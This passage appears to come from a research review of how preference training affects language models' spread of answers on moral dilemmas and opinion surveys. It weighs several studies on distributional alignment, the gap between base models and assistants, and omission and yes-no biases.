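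All these calculations describe training that reaches its optimum, but developers often stop earlier. Xiao and colleagues note that early stopping reduces the bias but can't remove it, because the model is still moving towards a biased target. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how far a real assistant has moved towards that target.

### Objectives that keep the spread

Xiao and colleagues worked out which penalty would make the trained model reproduce the judges' preferences. The answer is to drop the reference model and reward the model for the entropy of its answers, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. The objective becomes the average of reward − ln(probability), and its optimum is:

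new probability = exp(reward) ÷ Z

In the contested dilemma, the reward advantage of 0.41 gives odds of 1.5, so the model's answers split 60 to 40. In the other case, the advantage of 2.94 gives a split of 95 to 5. Both splits match people's answers exactly, whatever the base model's split was. This match requires that the entropy bonus have a weight of exactly 1 and that the judges represent the population of interest.

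The reference model did, however, keep the text readable. When Xiao and colleagues trained Meta's OPT 1.3B with the entropy bonus alone, its perplexity rose to about 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and a figure that high indicates gibberish. There are far more meaningless strings than meaningful ones, and a reward model trained on real replies may not score the meaningless ones low enough.

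Their solution applies the entropy bonus to replies that are reasonably probable under the reference model and the usual penalty to the rest. They measured success by the KL divergence between the trained model's preferences over pairs of replies and the reward model's preferences. The new method brought the two closer, lowering the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 in Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 in OPT 1.3B. In the same Llama comparison, average reply length rose from 108 to 254 tokens, but the entropy of the output fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so the text did not become more varied by that measure. The experiments used general chat data and compared the models with a reward model, not with people's answers to moral questions.

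Other fixes produce different spreads. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives, so that all good answers become equally likely. This suits a search for new chemical compounds, one of their applications, but on a moral question with two defensible verdicts it would produce a 50–50 split even if people divided 60–40. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that the model gives outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Without a KL penalty, rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 would produce a 60–40 split. A developer could use this to match a survey, but would first need to know what share of people gives each answer.

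### Opinion surveys before and after feedback training

In the best-known early comparison of real models, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They classed four as base models, although they warn that AI21's j1-grande may have had some instruction tuning. The other five had been trained with human feedback. For each question, the team normalized the probabilities that the model gave to the answer letters.

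The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model and the public have identical distributions of answers. It accounts for the order of the options, so "a fair amount" counts as closer to "a great deal" than "not at all" does. The table gives the scores of four OpenAI models against three groups of respondents.

| Respondents | davinci (base) | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
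|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.697 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.716 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.708 | 0.761 | 0.711 |

Santurkar and colleagues found that the feedback-trained models were relatively closer to liberals. However, text-davinci-003 was further than davinci even from very liberal respondents. If training had only shifted the model toward liberal views, it should have moved closer to them. A loss of spread would move it away from every group, and the team reports signs of such a loss. The model tended to give only the dominant view of certain groups, for example expressing more than 99% approval of Joe Biden.

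The base models' higher scores are less impressive than they look, because a model can score well without favoring any answer. Suppose a question has four ordered options and people divide 40, 30, 20 and 10% among them. A model that gave each letter the same probability would score 0.83, and one that always chose the most popular option would score 0.67. OpenAI's ada, a much smaller base model than davinci, scored higher than davinci with all three groups, which suggests that a high score may partly come from spreading probability evenly across the letters.

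The scores don't isolate the effect of preference training either. The drop from davinci to text-davinci-001 is larger than the drop from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, and only text-davinci-003 is known to have gone through reinforcement learning with a reward model. SFT can also narrow answers when its demonstrations are one-sided. These models are several generations old, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

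*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested the moral choices of 28 models in 687 scenarios with an obvious answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. Most models chose the commonsense action in the obvious scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. But some had clear preferences in the ambiguous scenarios, and the commercial models among them tended to agree with one another. Similar preference training could explain that agreement, but all 28 models had been tuned to follow instructions, so the study cannot show how their base models would have answered.

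### Fewer verdicts and fewer reasons

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, the study of Reddit dilemmas by Russo and colleagues, is more recent and compares models' verdicts with the distribution of human verdicts. The models it tested matched people least on the dilemmas where people disagreed most. Where only 50 to 60% of people share the majority verdict, a model that always gave that verdict would differ from the human distribution by about 45 points. OpenAI's models differed by about 34 points on those dilemmas, so their answers had narrowed but still varied somewhat.

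Drawing answers from a mixture of models reduced the overall gap to 22 points, from about 25 for OpenAI's models. On the most divisive dilemmas, though, its answers were still about 30 points from people's. Models from different companies evidently tend to favour the same verdicts.

The researchers also used a language model to extract the values, such as honesty or care, mentioned in each explanation of a moral judgment, and grouped 3,783 expressions into 60 values. The ten most common values accounted for 81.6% of mentions in the models' explanations, while people's ten most common accounted for 35.2%. Nine values appeared on both lists. Autonomy came first on both, but it made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The models therefore mostly used the same leading values as people, and mentioned less common ones far less often than people did.

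Part of this difference may come from how the comparison was made. Many Reddit users with different backgrounds and writing styles wrote the human explanations, while ten models following one prompt wrote the others. A single person who explained 1,618 verdicts might also rely on a few favourite values.

A model that gives a narrow range of answers may still be able to produce others. Russo and colleagues calculated which values people mention on each topic, drew a small set of them for each query and told the model to judge the dilemma by those values. The average gap between model and human verdicts fell from 22 points to 8, and on the most divided dilemmas from 31 to 5. The share of mentions that went to the ten leading values fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. Telling the models to answer as Reddit users of various ages and genders had not helped. The models could therefore produce a more human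 spread of verdicts when prompts gave them information about the human distribution.

The gap is largest where the formula predicts that narrowing does the most harm. However, none of the ten models was identified as a base model, so preference training may not be the cause.

### Training for good moral reasoning

In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training that preserves variety produces better moral answers, as it should if narrowing harms them. They found no such advantage. They trained one base model, Qwen2.5 7B, and one assistant, Llama 3.1 8B, on MoReBench, a collection of moral problems with detailed marking schemes written by people. An answer might gain points for considering everyone affected and lose points for harmful advice. The final score runs from −1 to 1.

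Four of the training methods maximize reward. The fifth, FlowRL, aims to make each reply's probability rise with its reward, so that several good replies keep a share of the probability. The table shows the average scores for single replies to practical dilemmas and to problems that require reasoning within a named moral theory.

| Method | Dilemmas, Qwen | Dilemmas, Llama | Theory, Qwen | Theory, Llama |
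|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

DAPO, a reward-maximizing method, came first in every column, but FlowRL beat PPO and GRPO in every column and REINFORCE++ in three of the four. The reward-maximizing methods also differed from one another as much as they differed from FlowRL, so DAPO's lead may come largely from other details of its design. The study shows that a model can do well without an objective that preserves variety, but it doesn't show that such objectives are generally worse.

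Zhang and colleagues argue that the result arises because good moral replies resemble one another. They plotted 500 high-scoring replies to each of several problems by similarity of meaning. In the six cases shown, replies to moral problems clustered more tightly than solutions to mathematical ones. They also compared six replies, from three differently trained models, to a problem in which a fashion blogger must decide whether to praise a poor dress in return for career opportunities. All six recommended writing an honest but constructive review and talking to the brand privately.

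Most people would probably give the blogger similar advice, so replies that agree with one another differ little from the spread of human opinion here. The marking schemes assess the quality of a single reply, and the researchers' other measure averages the scores of eight replies. Under either measure, a set of replies earns no credit for dividing as people do. A model could earn full marks on a contested dilemma with eight thoughtful arguments for the same verdict, and its distributional match would still be poor. The results are therefore evidence against the view that good moral reasoning requires varied answers, but they don't affect the calculations about human shares.

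### An adviser that does not mirror disagreement

Matching the distribution of human answers can be a poor aim for a model that gives advice. Suppose a woman asks whether she must lend money to her brother, and people divide 60 to 40 in favour of refusing. A perfectly matched model would have a 60% chance of telling her to refuse and a 40% chance of telling her to lend. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that users often see a single reply. In that case, she would get one verdict, chosen partly by chance, without seeing how people divide, and her sister might ask the same question and get the opposite verdict.

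People expect a good adviser to treat like cases alike. An adviser also should not copy human disagreement that comes from misread questions, anger or prejudice. Santurkar and colleagues say that an exact match with the American public may not be desirable, and they warn developers against treating the paper's score as a target. Xiao and colleagues aim to match preferences only on prompts that have no single correct answer.

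Even if an assistant should answer consistently, the majority's verdict may not be the right one to repeat. An assistant that gives millions of people the same answer to a contested question may persuade them that the question is settled. Preference training can also make an assistant nearly certain to give a verdict that only 60% of the judges favoured, so its consistency is a poor measure of how strong the case for that verdict is.

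A consistent adviser could still tell every user that opinion is divided and explain which side has the stronger reasons. Russo and colleagues similarly suggest combining several moral perspectives in one reply. Such a reply must accurately describe how opinion is divided, and GPT-4o's descriptions of American opinion were only roughly right.

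## When post-training brings answers closer to people and when it does not

Post-training can move a model's answers closer to people's or further from them. In the largest comparison of base models with the assistants trained from them, the base models predicted people's choices in repeated games much better, but the assistants more often did better on gambles and on the opening moves of a game. Further training on people's answers can also bring an assistant's distribution of answers closer to the human one. The choice of measure matters as much as the training, as an early study of causal and moral judgments shows.

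### Stories from psychology experiments

In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took 206 short stories from 24 cognitive science papers. The question is whether someone or something caused an outcome in 144 of the stories, and whether an act in a moral dilemma is permissible in the other 62. The team collected 25 yes-or-no answers from people for each story and compared them with the answers of models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They concluded that larger models and RLHF improve agreement with people.

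The study doesn't compare any base model with an assistant trained from it, so it can't show how post-training as a whole changed the answers. The team tested GPT-2, a base model, but no assistant made from it. The two smaller GPT-3 models appear in parts of the paper as text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001, which suggests that OpenAI had already tuned them to follow instructions. The most direct evidence about RLHF comes from comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF.

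To measure agreement, the researchers labeled each story "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" based on people's answers, using "ambiguous" when between 40 and 60% answered "yes". They labeled the stories in the same way from each model's probabilities and counted the matches. They also calculated the AUC for the unambiguous stories, and two measures of error based on the probability the model gave each answer.

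| Measure | Causal, text-davinci-002 | Causal, text-davinci-003 | Moral, text-davinci-002 | Moral, text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (higher is closer) | 37.8% | 41.3% | 32.3% | 20.2% |
| AUC (higher is closer) | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Mean absolute error (lower is closer) | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Cross-entropy (lower is closer) | 0.72 | 1.39 | 0.74 | 2.61 |

On the causal stories, text-davinci-003 was better at picking the answer most people gave, but its probabilities were further from people's answers. On the moral stories, it did worse on all four measures. A model that gave "yes" and "no" equal probability every time would have a cross-entropy of 0.69, so text-davinci-003's figure of 2.61 means it was often very confident in an answer that many people rejected. The agreement figures for moral stories have a margin of error of seven or eight percentage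 points, but the changes in the two error measures are large.

Some later assistants agreed with people more often on the moral stories, with GPT-4 highest at 41.9%. However, Nie and colleagues warn against comparing chat models with the older ones, because the team had to collect their answers differently. The chat services didn't supply probabilities, and when the team sampled ten replies to a few stories at a high temperature, it got the same answer every time. It therefore took one reply per story and treated it as certain unless it expressed uncertainty. Even GPT-4's score is poor. People's answers were ambiguous for 29 of the 62 stories, so a model that always split its probability evenly would have agreed with people 47% of the time.

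The researchers also measured which features of a story influenced the answers. People found a harmful act more permissible when it would also save the person acting. Claude v1 seemed to share this tendency, but text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4 favoured acts that benefited only others. Nie and colleagues point out that people often act in their own interest but want others to be altruistic, so a model trained on human preferences will not match how people tend to act. A much larger study has since tested a version of this idea.

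### Predicting choices in 120 model pairs

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with assistants from the same developers. The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game:

- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value each round, and the other player accepts or rejects.
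- In persuasion, a seller recommends products of varying quality over 20 rounds, and the buyer decides each time whether to buy.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price and can walk away to deal with someone else.
- In repeated matrix games, two players choose at the same time for ten rounds, and a table sets the payoff for each combination. One of these games is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate.

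For each decision, a model received the rules and everything that had happened so far, followed by the start of a record of the decision. The researchers read the probabilities of the possible answers and normalized them. They then correlated the model's probability of "accept" (or "buy", or "cooperate") with what people did. The model with the higher correlation in each pair won the comparison.

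| Decisions | Pairs in which the base model won | Pairs in which the assistant won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| **Total for repeated games** | **213** | **22** |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Persuasion, first round only | 23 | 30 |
| Negotiation, first round only | 33 | 39 |
| Matrix games played once | 14 | 57 |
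| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models and their assistants often differed widely. In bargaining, the correlation with people's choices was 0.45 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and −0.03 for the assistant. For the 70-billion-parameter version, it was 0.39 for the base model and −0.27 for the assistant, which tended to predict acceptance where people refused. The median gap was wider among models with at least 14 billion parameters than among those with fewer than 3 billion. The highest correlation for any base model in bargaining was about 0.45, which leaves most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

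Correlation is a different standard from majority match and distributional match. Suppose people accept one offer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. A model that gives acceptance a probability of 3% for the first offer and 1% for the second ranks the offers correctly, so its correlation can be high, although its probabilities are far from the human shares and it is wrong about the majority on the first offer. The 213 wins show that base models were better at telling which offers people would accept, but not that they reproduced the shares of people who accepted.

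### Format controls and filters

In the main comparison, which the base models won by almost ten to one, each base model received plain text and each assistant received its chat template, so Shapira and colleagues ran two controls. The base models still won by five to one when both models got plain text, and by 5.3 to one when both got the assistant's template, which the base models had not been trained to use. The format may account for part of the original ratio, but most of the base models' lead must come from their weights.

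The wording of the instructions made little difference either. In bargaining and negotiation, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons across ten versions of the prompt, including one that cast the player as selfish and one that asked for a prediction of what a participant had decided. But the prompt had to end with a structured record to complete. When it ended with "Answer:" or "I" instead, the probability that base models gave to the possible decisions fell from about 90% to below 10%.

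The researchers made only 235 of the 480 comparisons possible with 120 pairs and four games, because they applied two filters. The first removed a pair from a game if either model gave the possible decisions less than 80% of its probability on average. Normalized figures mean very little when a model gives almost no probability to any of the possible answers, as most of Google's Gemma assistants did in persuasion. The second removed pairs in which both models had a correlation below 0.3.

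The second filter treats the two models alike, but it raises the ratio in the base models' favor. Assistants seldom reached 0.3 in these games, so most of the remaining pairs were ones where the base model had done well. With the first filter alone, the base models would have led 284 to 50. With no filters they would have led 380 to 100, which is under four to one but still a clear lead. The evidence is weakest for persuasion. Shapira and colleagues write that the lead is statistically significant at every setting of the filters, but their table for persuasion includes results of 40 to 28 and 39 to 28, which could easily be due to chance.

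The reported odds against chance, more than 10⁴⁰ to one, are also too high. The calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent, but 32 of the 120 pairs are Qwen models, and some pairs share a base model or an assistant. A better reason for confidence is that base models won most comparisons in all seven of the largest families.

### Where the assistants predicted better

Assistants did better when there was no history of play. In the first round of bargaining they won 61 pairs to 32, but from the second round onwards they lost 82 to 4. They also led in the first round of negotiation and persuasion, but those leads were small enough to be due to chance.

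Shapira and colleagues then tested 2,416 matrix games that people had played only once, covering about 93,000 decisions. The assistant won in 57 pairs and the base model in 14, and assistants led in all 12 types of game. This result is hard to interpret because the appendix lists correlations with human choices that are close to zero for every base model and assistant in these games. If those figures are right, neither kind of model predicted people's choices, and a filter requiring a correlation of 0.3 would have removed every pair. The table may contain a mistake, but the researchers don't explain the discrepancy, so the 57 wins deserve less weight than the results for bargaining.

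The lottery results are firmer. People chose between two gambles, such as a 60% chance of $10 (and otherwise $2) or an 80% chance of $7 (and otherwise $1). Many models predicted these choices well, with the assistant doing better in 62 pairs and the base model in 28. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation with people's choices rose from 0.19 in the base model to 0.67 in the assistant. Before filtering, however, the base model had the higher correlation in 21 of the 32 Qwen pairs, and the largest Qwen base models were already near 0.8. Post-training may therefore have helped mainly where the base model had trouble using the description of the gambles, which would be a gain in competence unrelated to which choices people approve of.

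### Approved conduct and actual conduct

Shapira and colleagues explain their results by distinguishing how people think one should act from how they do act. Raters reward replies that are cooperative, fair and socially appropriate. In a long game, however, people bluff, hold grudges and punish an opponent for earlier insults, even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. On this account, post-training makes a model expect the conduct that people approve of. This improves its predictions when people behave that way and worsens them otherwise.

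This account fits the broad pattern, but the study didn't measure which moves raters approve of. For the games played once, its standard was the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by switching alone. Assistants' predictions correlated more strongly with the equilibrium than base models' did, averaging 0.41 compared with 0.28. But the equilibrium describes self-interested play. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is for each player to betray the other, which raters looking for cooperative replies would be unlikely to reward. "Normative" here covers both what is rational for a player and what is decent, and these can be opposite moves.

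The researchers also connect their results to the narrowing that KL-penalized training produces, but narrowing alone can't explain them. If training favoured acceptance by the same factor in every situation, an assistant would give acceptance a higher probability, but its ranking of offers by their chance of success would stay the same. For the correlation to fall from 0.39 to −0.27, training must favour different answers in different situations.

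A simpler explanation, which does not involve approval, is that base models learn to continue a document in keeping with what came before. If a player has turned down three offers in a row, a model that continues the pattern will predict a fourth refusal. An assistant may have lost some of this habit because its training rewards a good answer to the latest request. If this explanation is right, the base model's lead should appear only once there is some history to continue. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the advantage comes from modelling the opponent, from using the history or from the novelty of long games.

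Their results don't show how easily an assistant's knowledge of actual conduct can be recovered, either. They argue that post-training changes which behaviour a model expresses and leaves its knowledge intact. Yet base models beat assistants in 105 comparisons and lost 3 when the prompt asked them to predict what a participant had decided. If the assistants still had the knowledge, asking for a prediction was not enough to bring it out.

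A better test would use situations with no history of play, in which people often act differently from the way they approve of. For example, most people would say that you should hand in a lost wallet, but some of them would keep it. If base models predicted the number of wallets kept better than assistants did, approval would be the more likely explanation. If both predicted it equally well, the history of play would be the more likely explanation.

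### From games to moral questions

All of these results concern choices in games rather than moral judgments, and a player can reject a low offer without judging it to be wrong.

*Is it wrong to take £40 from a neighbour's purse?* is about what people approve of, while *Would people take it if nobody could find out?* is about what they do. Shapira and colleagues' account predicts that post-training will do the most damage to answers to the second question. People answer the first by approving or disapproving, so a model that has learned what people approve of should match their answers well. That seems plausible for acts that nearly everyone condemns, but on contested acts an assistant can learn the majority's view and still miss how many people disagree with it.

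When people were divided over a Reddit dilemma, the assistants that Russo and colleagues tested did not reproduce the spread of human judgments. The difference between what people approve of and what they do can't explain this, because the study compared the assistants' verdicts with people's verdicts.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tests the contrast on a moral subject by giving six assistants short scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime. The crime ranges from minor to critical, and the culprit is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The assistants answer one of three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, or "Do you report it?"

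The assistants nearly always said that reporting the culprit was right, with a median rate above 90% for every model. They predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the culprit was close to the witness. In one scenario, a witness sees a best friend clearing valuables out of a house. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that the witness should report the friend, because justice and other people's safety matter more than the friendship, but predicted that loyalty would keep people from doing so. When asked what they themselves would do, all six models gave answers closer to what they had said was right than to what they had predicted people would do.

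These assistants can therefore distinguish what people approve of from what they actually do, when asked for one or the other. This makes it less likely that post-training removes knowledge of how people behave, at least for a familiar conflict between loyalty and law. The accuracy of the predictions is less certain, because the human check consisted of four annotators judging 80 scenarios.

The researchers suggest that post-training may be why the models' own decisions follow moral rules, but they tested no base models, and the tendency could instead come from human text. Someone who writes a post about what he would do if he saw a burglary may well describe something braver than what he would really do. A base model continuing that post would also choose the action people approve of, and the assistant could have inherited this tendency.

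### Training on people's own answers

Whether post-training brings a model's answers closer to people's depends partly on what developers train the model to produce. Preference optimization rewards the answer that judges prefer, but developers can also train a model to match the share of people who give each answer.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, fine-tuned language models on American opinion surveys. Each training example contained a survey question, a description of a group, such as people living in the South, and the percentage of that group who chose each option. One question asked how likely it is these days that a woman will lose a job or promotion to an equally or less qualified man. The training penalized the model by the KL divergence from the group's answers to the model's, which is lowest when the two sets of percentages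 are equal. The penalty in pretraining is also lowest when the model's probabilities match its data, but here the data came from a survey sample instead of whoever had posted online.

The researchers trained four models on 3,229 questions and tested them on questions from other surveys. They measured the Wasserstein distance, which is larger when wrong answers are further from the right one on an ordered scale. On one test set, spreading probability evenly over the options gave a distance of 0.178, and two samples of real respondents differed by about 0.031. With the best prompt, Llama 2 7B reached 0.173, barely better than an even spread, and training reduced this to 0.106. Training reduced Llama 3 70B's distance from 0.138 to 0.094. The best result on this test set was still about three times the distance between two human samples. The improvement carried over to surveys by a different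 organization and to groups that were not in the training data.

These were public opinion questions, and some touched on moral subjects. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*, Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) used moral judgments from the Scruples collection. In one part, Dilemmas, people judge which of two actions is less ethical. The other, Anecdotes, contains Reddit posts whose writers ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers fine-tuned three assistants and measured the cross-entropy between the models' probabilities and people's judgments. Lower cross-entropy means a closer match.

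| Assistant | Dilemmas, before | Dilemmas, after | Anecdotes, before | Anecdotes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 0.732 | 0.699 | 0.697 | 0.650 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.670 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.743 | 0.684 | 0.853 | 0.601 |

All six scores improved, but some of the gains are tiny. An even split between the two answers would score 0.693, and two of the three models still did slightly worse than that on Dilemmas after training. Even a perfect match to people's answers would score only 0.02 better than an even split, at 0.673, on a question that divides people 60 to 40. A second measure, of how well a model predicts the vote counts, improved by 5 to 32%.

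One of the paper's examples again shows that a model can agree with the majority without matching the share of people who gave each answer. It compared posting amateur piano recordings to a forum for pianists with being angry at a boyfriend for not trusting one's account of where one is. People divided 80 to 20. Before fine-tuning, all three smaller assistants favoured the minority's answer, and Zephyr gave it 98%. OpenAI's model gave the majority's answer 99.8%. Senthilkumar and colleagues describe this as a success, and the model did favour the same answer as most people, but its figure was about 20 points above the human share.

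The experiment is weaker evidence about distributions than the survey study. The researchers describe converting the Reddit votes into shares and then reducing them to a majority label, so it isn't clear which the models learned from. In Dilemmas, "yes" stood for the first action and "no" for the second, and some of the improvement may have come from correcting a preference for one of those words. Still, all three models had already been through post-training, and whatever effect that had on their moral answers, a further round with human judgments as the target moved those answers closer to people's.

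The moral judgments in Scruples come from Reddit users and paid online workers, so a model that matched them perfectly could still predict the wider public's views poorly.

### Capability and distance from an American sample

More capable models don't necessarily come closer to people either. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* compared 21 assistants from six companies with a nationally representative sample of Americans. The assistants rated how wrong 116 acts were on a scale from 0 to 4. Each act violates one moral foundation or breaks a harmless convention. In one loyalty example, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year.

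The assistants ranked the categories in roughly the same order as people did. On average, they judged offences against care, fairness and liberty more severely than the Americans, and offences against loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The largest difference was on loyalty. When the author plotted the models by their ratings, newer and more capable models from nearly every company lay further from the human sample than older and smaller ones.

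This seems to contradict Nie and colleagues, who found that larger models generally agreed with people more. The difficulty of the tasks may explain the difference. Nie and colleagues' stories are intricate, and small models often misread them. The team checked ten errors from each of two models on causal stories and found that text-curie-001 had got the facts of the story wrong in eight, and GPT-4 in none. A model that understands such stories better will agree with people more often, whatever its values. The 116 acts take one sentence each, and any of the 21 assistants could probably understand them, so greater capability had less effect on agreement and differences in values could show.

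The study cannot separate the effect of scale from that of post-training, because both changed from model to model and the author tested no base models. A company's newest model is usually larger than its predecessor, but it has also been trained on different text and had different, often longer, post-training. The similarity between models from the same company doesn't show which is responsible, because they may share pretraining data as well as post-training methods. One of the author's suggestions does point to post-training, namely that loyalty often conflicts with honesty and developers train assistants to be honest.

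The results also concern average ratings. If half the Americans rated an act 0 and half rated it 4, a model that always answered 2 would match their average exactly, though none of them chose 2. To find out where the drift comes from, a researcher could have base models and assistants of several sizes from one family rate the same 116 acts, then compare the full spread of ratings. If larger base models were also further from the Americans than smaller ones, pretraining would be at least partly responsible. If this were true only of the assistants, post-training would more likely be the cause.

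## Preference for inaction and for the word "no"

When an assistant advises against an act, the advice may be a response to that particular act, but it may also come from a general bias. Omission bias is a tendency to favour doing nothing, whatever the act is. Yes-no bias, as it applies here, is a tendency to answer "no", whether "no" means acting or not acting. Either bias can make an assistant seem to follow a moral rule when it doesn't. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports both biases in assistants, and its comparison of three versions of one model suggests that chat training causes them.

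### Four questions about a roommate

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the problem with an everyday choice. You are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. Do you leave the call to help? Do you stay on the call rather than help? Someone who answers "no" to both contradicts themselves, because the first answer means staying on the call and the second means leaving it.

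These two questions can expose a preference for "no", but they can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a belief that work comes first, because both would produce "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. To tell them apart, a researcher has to reverse the starting point, so that the meeting hasn't begun, you are already sitting with your roommate, and helping her means staying where you are. The table shows how four imaginary respondents would answer.

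| Situation and question | Prefers inaction | Prefers "no" | Always helps | Puts work first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the call: do you leave to help? | no | no | yes | no |
| On the call: do you stay on it? | yes | no | no | yes |
| With your roommate: do you leave for the meeting? | no | no | no | yes |
| With your roommate: do you stay with her? | yes | no | yes | no |

A real model may have several of these tendencies at once, and a researcher can estimate each one from the four answers together. Suppose a model answers "yes" 20%, 50%, 10% and 60% of the time, in the order of the table. The average is 35%, so the model tends towards "no". Its answers favour acting 20%, 50%, 10% and 40% of the time, an average of 30%, so it also tends towards inaction. Its answers favour helping 20%, 50%, 90% and 60% of the time, an average of 55%. A researcher who asked only the first question would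 see 80% "no" and might conclude that the model favours work over friends, although across all four questions it slightly favours helping them.

### Four assistants compared with Americans

In their first study, Cheung and colleagues compared how 285 people from a representative American sample and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1) answered 13 moral dilemmas and nine collective action problems. The dilemmas set costs and benefits against a moral rule, on subjects such as medically assisted suicide and whistle-blowing (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The collective action problems set self-interest against the good of a group, as in deciding whether to save water during a drought.

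In the moral dilemmas, the assistants favoured inaction more strongly than people did. According to Dolan, they did so whether or not the action would break a moral rule. Respect for rules therefore can't fully explain the preference, because a model guided by rules would have chosen to act whenever a rule required it.

The assistants were also more altruistic than people in the collective action problems, but this may reflect the same bias toward inaction. 404 Media reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The assistants also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant changing nothing, such as staying in a job you hate because it helps many people. If the two kinds of problem were otherwise comparable, all of the assistants' extra altruism came from cases where the altruistic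 choice was to change nothing.

For the second study, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions and recruited 474 more people. The preference for inaction appeared again. Most of the assistants also tended to answer "no", so a change of wording could reverse their advice. In an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, GPT-4o was the exception.

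The third study, with 491 people, used everyday conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" and found both biases again. 404 Media reports an average gap between "yes" and "no" of 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four assistants, or about two to seven times the human gap.

### Llama 3.1 before and after chat training

Of the four studies, only the fourth compares a base model with its assistant. In it, Cheung and colleagues tested three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat model, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chat model had strong omission and yes-no biases, while the base model and Centaur did not.

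Centaur is a useful control because it was also fine-tuned from a base model. Its results suggest that fine-tuning doesn't automatically produce these biases and that the content of the training matters. However, Centaur was trained on people's choices in experiments, which should have pulled its answers towards those of the human participants. Its results therefore don't show whether other kinds of fine-tuning, such as training on ordinary instructions, would also leave a model free of the biases.

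The base model's lack of bias is harder to interpret, because random answers would show no bias either. It is informative only if the model also favours some outcomes consistently. Random answering is a concern with small base models, since the smaller Llama 3.1 base model barely beat chance when Alizadeh and colleagues asked it directly about simpler moral claims.

People have some omission bias, so a base model that imitated them well should have a little of it too. The absence of a strong bias is consistent with that. A complete absence would be more surprising, and would suggest that the base model answered partly at random or that people's writing doesn't reflect their preference for inaction.

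Maier told Dolan that the biases came from aligning the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. The claim in the paper's abstract is only that they "likely arise" from fine-tuning. The comparison has no checkpoints between the base model and the assistant, so it can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference optimization. Samway and colleagues found that DPO made the stated reasons of larger models more deontological, but a change in reasons is different from a reluctance to act. Studies of other cognitive biases have traced some of them to pretraining.

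The yes-no bias may arise because users often ask about things they should not do, such as mixing a medicine with alcohol, and raters prefer replies that say so. Training would then reward "no" much more often than "yes", and the model might start to favour "no" even in questions where the word does not advise against doing something. If this conjecture is right, the bias should weaken when developers balance their training data so that "yes" is the cautious answer as often as "no".

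### What a "no" consists of

A model may answer "no" because it rejects what the question proposes, because it favors the word, or because of where the option appears in the prompt. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these influences using 20 dilemmas, some from Cheung and colleagues. Huang asked whether the model approved or opposed a course of action, reversed the order of "yes" and "no", and in other trials replaced the two words with neutral labels such as A and B. The study ran about 1.35 million trials on ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations.

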